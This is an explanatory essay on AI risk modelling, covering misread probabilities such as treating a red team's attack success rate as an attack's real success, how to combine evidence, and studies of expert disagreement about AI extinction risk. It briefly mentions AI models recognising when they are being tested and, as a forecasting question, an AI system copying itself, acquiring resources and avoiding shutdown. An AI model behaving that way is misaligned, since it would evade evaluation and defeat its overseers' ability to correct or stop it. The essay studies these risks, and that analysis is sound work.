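The two proposals treat independence differently. Two events are independent if one happening does not change the probability of the other. Suppose an attack has two steps. Half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 per cent of the time. The average success rate is 50 per cent for each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25 per cent for the whole attack. The true figure is 41 per cent, because most attackers who complete the first step are skilled.

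SaferAI avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded. Here that is 82 per cent for the second step, which, multiplied by the 50 per cent for the first, gives a 41 per cent chance that both succeed. But the method works only if the experts notice the condition. An expert who answers "50 per cent" for the second step has given the correct average for all attackers, rather than the probability for those who succeeded at the first step.

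The method still treats alternative routes to the same goal as independent, and it does not link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people. In the Berkeley proposal, analysts draw an arrow wherever they think one variable affects another, so a reader can see which links they have left out. But each added arrow means more probabilities to estimate. A yes-or-no variable that depends on three others of the same kind needs eight, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attacks that lead to better defences, which then change the attacks.

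SaferAI's approach is easier to complete, but the Berkeley approach is easier to check for missing links. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares the two and notes that most current risk models assume that factors are independent, which it calls "rarely justified". For instance, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

### Why the evidence is hard to combine

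The same paper reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They discussed how to combine benchmarks, incident records and expert estimates, and found no settled method.

Benchmarks measure ability, not harm. Participants also worried that AI models may recognise a test, that developers may train models for it, and that laboratories report results in different formats. Incident records are incomplete and often omit what the AI did. The usual software vulnerability databases, for example, typically do not record whether AI was involved. As more attackers use AI for routine work, researchers will also find it harder to learn what those attackers could have done without it.

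Experts can fill some of these gaps, but they base their opinions on benchmarks and incidents. An analyst who treats a benchmark score and an expert's interpretation of that score as separate evidence counts the same evidence twice. Simulated experts, which are AI models that estimate the danger of AI, may also share the weaknesses of the systems they assess.

Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as a set of imaginary observations. Suppose an expert thinks that 10 per cent of phishing emails succeed, and the analyst counts this opinion as 20 emails, two of them successful. A field study then finds 24 successes among 80 emails. The combined estimate is 26 out of 100, or 26 per cent. This is sound if "success" means the same thing in both sources. If the expert meant a theft of money and the study counted clicks on a link, the 26 per cent is an estimate of neither the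 theft rate nor the click rate.

The workshop paper adds that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios. A regulator who reads the summed risk of nine scenarios as the total risk would underestimate it, even if the estimate for each scenario were correct.

### One number in the wrong place

An invented example shows how much a misreading can change a result. Twenty criminal groups each try once a year to shut down a power grid, and each attempt has a 0.005 probability of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1 a year, or one a decade.

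Half the groups then start using an AI model, and 30 per cent of those, or three groups, get useful help. This raises their probability of success to 0.02, while the probability for each of the other 17 groups stays at 0.005. The expected number of successes becomes 3 × 0.02 + 17 × 0.005 = 0.145, an increase of 0.045.

A red team reports an attack success rate of 0.8 for the model, which means that the team got a prohibited answer to 80 per cent of its test requests. The table shows what happens when people put this figure, or the measured uplift, in the wrong place.

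| Reading | Calculation | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 × 0.02 + 17 × 0.005 | 0.145 |
| 0.8 is the chance that an attack on the grid succeeds | 20 × 0.8 | 16 |
| 0.8 is the chance that each of the 20 groups gets usable help | 16 × 0.02 + 4 × 0.005 | 0.34 |
| AI makes every group four times as likely to succeed | 20 × 0.02 | 0.4 |

The figure of 16 comes from treating the red team's success in getting a prohibited answer from the model as if it were the criminals' success in taking down the grid.

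Two mistakes produce the figure of 0.34. The first is including ten groups that never use the model, and correcting this alone lowers the total to 0.22. The second is treating any prohibited answer as usable help, although an answer can be wrong or too hard to follow, as many novices in the biology trials found.

The figure of 0.4 comes from applying a fourfold uplift to all 20 groups, when only the three that got usable help averaged that much. The average uplift across all 20 is 1.45.

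An analyst would probably catch the first error, because 16 successful attacks a year would be hard to miss. The smaller errors are more likely to go unnoticed, because five years without a successful attack would do little to reveal them. The chance of that happening is about 48 per cent if the true rate is 0.145 successful attacks a year, and about 18 per cent if it is 0.34.

Incident records for the same attacks can mislead too. About 66 per cent of successes would come from groups that use AI, and 41 per cent from groups that got usable help from it. But AI would account for only 31 per cent of successes, because some attacks by the groups it helped would have worked anyway. A database entry marked "AI involved" could belong to any of these three categories.

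Such errors can change a decision. Suppose that 80 per cent of the groups using the model get past its safeguards, the same rate as the red team, and that 37.5 per cent of those get usable help, which gives the 30 per cent in the example. A new safeguard halves the red team's success rate, which lowers the expected number of successes from 0.145 to 0.1225. If each success costs €10 million, the safeguard is worth €225,000 a year. Someone who believes that it cuts the number of successful attacks from 16 to eight will value it at €80 million. If the safeguard costs €1 million a year, it will seem worth buying to that person but will cost more than it saves.

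### Glossaries, full descriptions and separate evidence

A shared glossary is the easiest remedy. ISO's risk management vocabulary, ISO 31073, can keep one author from using "risk" for an average error while another uses it for a harm. But it would not have prevented the mistakes with the power grid. Its definition of likelihood, the "chance of something happening", fits the 0.8, the 0.3 and the 0.02 equally well, so authors who agreed on the definition could still insert the wrong number.

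Narrower terms help a little more. Murray and colleagues use "efficacy uplift" for an increase in an attack's probability of success and "volume uplift" for an increase in the number of attacks. In the power grid example, there is no volume uplift, since the groups make 20 attempts with or without AI. But the efficacy uplift could be 4 or 1.45, depending on which groups the author includes.

Describing each event in full would prevent all three errors in the table. The red team would report "the probability that the model gives a prohibited answer to one of our test requests". The analyst needs "the probability that a group using the model gets help it can use in an attack on the grid". A reader who sees both descriptions is unlikely to swap the numbers. Authors should also state the conditions on each probability, because 0.02 is the probability of success only for a group that has already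 received usable help.

Long descriptions take time. In SaferAI's ransomware model, each expert had to give estimates for 50 combinations of factor and benchmark task, and a long description of each would have slowed the work further. Experts can also overlook a condition they have been given, as the one who ignored the baseline did. Asking them to restate the question in their own words before they answer would catch some of these mistakes. Planting a few false values, as SaferAI did with its reviewer, tests whether people are checking the numbers.

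Authors can also report each kind of evidence separately before combining it. A reader could then see that 0.8 came from a red team and 0.005 from past attacks, and could replace either figure without redoing the whole assessment. Participants in the workshop wanted a similar record of the assumptions behind each number, including the supporting evidence and the authors' confidence. Authors would then know which numbers to revise when a more capable AI model appears. Some details may be too sensitive to publish, but participants suggested that a risk model's structure is often more useful to outsiders than its exact values, and safer to share.

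### Whether numbers hide disagreement

One objection to these calculations is that experts can seem to agree because they give the same number, even when they disagree about the risk behind it. Suppose two experts both estimate 0.145 successful attacks a year on the power grid. One thinks that AI greatly helps three groups, while the other thinks that it slightly helps all ten groups that use it, raising their probability of success from 0.005 to 0.0095. They would give the police different advice, because arresting the three most dangerous groups would prevent 0.06 attacks a year according to the first expert and less than half that number according to the second.

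Adding a range around the number does not always help. Murray and colleagues checked whether each human expert gave wider ranges for answers further from the group's average, as experts might if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation varied from 0.8 for one expert to 0.08 for another, so the width of a range was sometimes almost no guide to how far the answer was from the average. Workshop participants also warned that a very detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy when the data behind it are poor.

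Words hide disagreement at least as well. Both experts could have agreed that AI provides "meaningful uplift" to attackers, and so could a third who expected ten times as many attacks. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Numerical predictions are also easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, the modelers have to explain why, whereas almost any result could be reconciled with a prediction of a "significant" rise.

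The reply is convincing for the separate factors but not for the total. If one expert wrote "three groups, 0.02" and the other wrote "ten groups, 0.0095", anyone who saw both answers would know what to ask them next.

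## Whether the disagreements are about words or about facts

When two experts give different probabilities for an AI catastrophe, they may expect different futures or have different events in mind. The test for translation failures can tell these cases apart if both experts answer about the same event, time period and minimum level of harm.

Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10 per cent and another at 0.5 per cent. Someone asks both how likely AI is to cause at least a million deaths in a single year before 2050. If both answer 1 per cent, they were using "catastrophe" for different events. If they answer 10 and 0.5 per cent again, they disagree about facts, such as how capable AI will become. Even if both answer 1 per cent, they may disagree about whether that is low enough to keep building more powerful models, which is a question of values. The experts should answer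 before they try to persuade each other, because an argument can also change someone's mind about the facts.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) shows that people on both sides of public arguments about AI use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably. Some writers use "existential" only for human extinction, while others include a permanent collapse or dystopia. Someone who expects AI to take power from humans permanently but leave them alive could call the existential risk zero under the first definition and high under the second.

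### The persuasion tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people with opposing views answered the same precise questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The table shows the median answers of the AI specialists and the superforecasters to two questions about AI and the year 2100.

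| Event by 2100 | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% | 0.38% |

Even when the event, period and threshold were fixed, the specialists' estimate was almost six times as high as the other group's for the first event and eight times as high for the second. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

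Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, particularly when a forecast is too distant for anyone to check it and embarrass them. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This tendency may explain why people did not change their minds, but it doesn't show which side was right.

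### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They recruited 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants who worked on AI safety or knew the subject well. For eight weeks, the two groups read, debated online and met in pairs for video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

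Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The debate did not cause all of this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Another moved some probability to an AI "takeover", which the definition excludes unless it leads to extinction or collapse, so the forecast fell with no sign that the participant had become less worried about AI.

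The researchers also asked about other harms and a longer period.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | About 20 points |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 points |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low wellbeing because of AI, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

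The groups' estimates were closer on the second question than on the first as a ratio, but further apart in percentage points. The concerned group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe and 32 times for the deaths of 60 per cent of humanity. On the third question, the groups were much closer by both measures.

The two groups disagreed on the first question even though they used the same definition, so the last row doesn't show that the whole dispute was about words. Much of that disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450.

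The label "sceptic" could itself cause misunderstanding, because a reader might assume that a sceptic thinks AI is safe. One of the sceptics wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." A newspaper could truthfully report that sceptics put the risk at either about one in a thousand or 30 per cent, and few readers would guess that the same people gave both numbers.

### Questions that could change minds

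Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants to find "cruxes", questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points on average.

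This effect is small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of learning something that raises that estimate to 1 per cent, since 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. An unlikely discovery could therefore change a sceptic's mind a great deal and still have a small average effect.

The groups also reasoned from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the example of the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Agreeing on definitions would not settle this, because the groups disagree about what counts as good evidence.

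Each side could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Some participants still felt misunderstood by the other group, though, and a person can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing. Opponents often work together without clearly changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of such projects in general, found that about 34 per cent of participants reported a change in beliefs, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

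The researchers chose people who disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how divided experts are in general. They also compared forecasters with AI specialists, not machine learning researchers with security researchers.

### Forecasts that time has tested

Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and superforecasters 9.7 per cent.

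These disagreements were about facts, and the specialists' forecasts proved more accurate. That is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of how fast AI would advance, but it is weaker evidence about extinction, because AI can progress quickly without causing it. Across all 38 questions with known outcomes, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was not clearly related to their views on existential risk.

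The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly over three years. It asked them what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23 per cent, which an early account of the results reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who was certain that 23 panellists in 100 would choose "rapid" would also have answered 23 per cent, while thinking it almost impossible that most of the panel would choose it. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the mistake. Everyone had answered the same carefully worded question, and the error arose when someone summarised the answers.

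*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is the institute's account of the panel's eighth round, which repeated a question from the first round, in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating the question helps to separate a change of opinion from a change of wording.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the source of disagreements in ordinary conversation. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), they used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them. The models then compared optimists with pessimists and classified the premises on which they parted ways. For existential risk, the root disagreements were of these kinds:

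| Kind of disagreement | Example of a question | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Could good AI systems contain the damage done by bad ones? | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | Have people always found defences against new technologies? | 19.0% |
| Values | Is a small risk of extinction worth taking for large benefits? | 11.1% |
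| Definitions | Does permanent loss of control count as a catastrophe? | About 4% |

The first three kinds of disagreement are about past, present or future facts, and they make up about 85 per cent of the total. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually and whether people could recover from its failures.

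Only about a quarter of the opposing pairs on AI companions contradicted each other, compared with 82 per cent on existential risk. In the other pairs on companions, one conclusion was hopeful and the other gloomy, but one person could consistently hold both. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion company, said that companions reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the loneliness measurements but questioned whether an artificial partner can provide what people value in a human relationship.

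The 4 per cent figure for disagreements about definitions may be too low. Speakers left about 40 per cent of their definitions unstated, so the language models had to infer them. If two guests use "control" in different senses without explaining either, a model could easily misclassify their disagreement as one about causes. Podcast guests may also differ from people who write risk assessments, in which a technical term such as "attack success rate" can have several exact meanings. The study is good evidence that the public argument about extinction is mostly not about the meanings of words, but it can't show how often security engineers misread machine learning papers.

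### Whether unfamiliarity explains scepticism

Another possibility is that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI system with almost any goal would find it useful to keep itself running and acquire resources, or had only heard the name. Twenty-one per cent knew the term well or fairly well, though the paper's abstract gives the impression that only 21 per cent had heard of it.

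Yet 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The consensus is weaker than that figure suggests, because 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those answers can be consistent because neither statement specifies an event, a period or a probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent might be concerned about it and still think that people who say 50 per cent are exaggerating.

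People who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than from disagreement with it. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also be reversed, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

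Only about 10 per cent of the people Field emailed responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been more likely to do so. About 9 per cent of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. They knew the terms much better than the others and strongly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated. This small group could produce much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

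Field also gave participants randomly chosen passages to read, which is a better test of cause and effect. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. None had a clear effect on opinions, which is evidence against the idea that a few pages can make sceptics worry. But the sample was small, and a short passage can't replace years of study.

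A public talk at Harvard had a larger effect. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued there that advanced AI could cause extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after the talk. Among the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it.

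Hearing the argument can clearly change newcomers' estimates, at least for an evening and in front of the person who made it. But if unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the newcomers should have started with lower estimates than everyone else, and they did not. They had also chosen to attend a talk about AI and extinction, so the result may not apply to sceptics who would not attend one. Rosenberg and colleagues' sceptics better represent that group, and after a median of 80 hours they had hardly changed their estimates.

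### Communities that seldom meet

Researchers who rarely work together have fewer chances to notice that they use a word differently. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics, using 6,442 papers from major conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one field, and about 5 per cent of papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two fields.

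The first figure depends on the sizes of the fields. If one had 90 per cent of the researchers and the other 10 per cent, 82 per cent of collaborations would stay within a field even if people chose their partners at random. The second figure is more worrying, because contact between the fields depends on a few people who might move to other work. Neither figure shows that the fields misunderstand each other, and even co-authors can disagree about what a word means.

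In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe how one of these communities produces its knowledge. They trace its ideas to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and to longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. They argue that online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions reinforce one another, so the community's moral convictions and factual claims develop together.

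If that is right, some disagreements will be hard to classify as being about facts or about values. A person who cares deeply about future generations has more reason to study extinction, and may then meet mostly people who think it likely. This could explain how the belief spreads, but it doesn't make the belief false. Sceptics have communities too, and the superforecasters in the tournament may have influenced one another in the same way.

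Communities can also demand different amounts of evidence for the same claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that most AI research rewards good average performance, whereas research on keeping advanced AI under control has to rule out the worst failures. Two researchers could agree that a system passed 99.9 per cent of its tests but disagree about whether anyone should call it safe, and spelling out the test result would not resolve their disagreement.

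The contrast is less sharp in practice. In a pilot study of ten papers on making AI behave as intended, Navaie found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited independent verification of its main claim. The sample is small and only one person judged the papers, so these proportions are very uncertain, but they suggest that researchers don't always meet the standard their field is supposed to require.

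### Giving both groups the same sentence

None of these studies gave machine learning and security researchers the same risk statement and compared how they understood it. In a fairly simple experiment of this kind, half of each group could read, "A harmful hijacking of this AI agent is unlikely." The other half could read, "We estimate a 10 per cent chance that, during 2027, at least one customer will lose money because someone hijacks this AI agent." Everyone would then say whether the company should release the agent.

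Suppose 70 per cent of the machine learning researchers and 30 per cent of the security researchers approve the release after reading the short sentence. After reading the long one, 45 per cent of the machine learning researchers and 40 per cent of the security researchers approve it. The gap between the groups would shrink from 40 percentage points to five, so the wording would account for 35 points of it. The remaining five might reflect chance, different attitudes to risk, or doubts about the estimate.

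The closest evidence is Wintle and colleagues' finding that members of the public understood probability words as intended far more often when the numbers were given beside them. This makes it plausible that fuller statements would help specialists too, but it can't show how large the difference between the two professions is. The forecasting studies show that large disagreements about extinction remain after everyone accepts a definition, but they didn't measure how much larger the disagreements would have been without one.

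### When loose words are useful

Groups that can't agree on a precise definition may stop working together. In a 1989 paper, Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer studied how groups with different aims cooperated at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its scientists wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted to earn money, but all of them could work with the same animal specimens. Star and Griesemer called such things "boundary objects", which are loose enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for all of them to recognise.

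In 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and company leaders signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". The statement gives no probability, so people who put the risk at 1 per cent and people who put it at 50 per cent could both sign. In Kestin and Soares' audience, 93 per cent agreed with it before the talk, although only 57 per cent put the risk at 40 per cent or more. A statement with a number would have had fewer supporters and might have drawn less attention to the problem.

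Loose wording becomes a problem when someone has to act on it. Suppose the signatories' governments agree to halt the training of any model that poses a "serious risk of extinction". If one official takes "serious" to mean at least 1 per cent and another takes it to mean at least 20 per cent, the first would stop some models that the second would allow. Each government could then accuse the other of breaking the agreement, though both had followed it as they understood it.

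The museum combined this looseness with strict rules. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, required collectors to record where and when they had found each animal. The collectors didn't need to share his theory of evolution, but a skin without a place and a date was of little use to him. People who write AI risk assessments could cooperate in a similar way. They could leave "safety" and "serious risk" undefined in a declaration of shared aims, but state the event, period and population for every probability that someone else will use.
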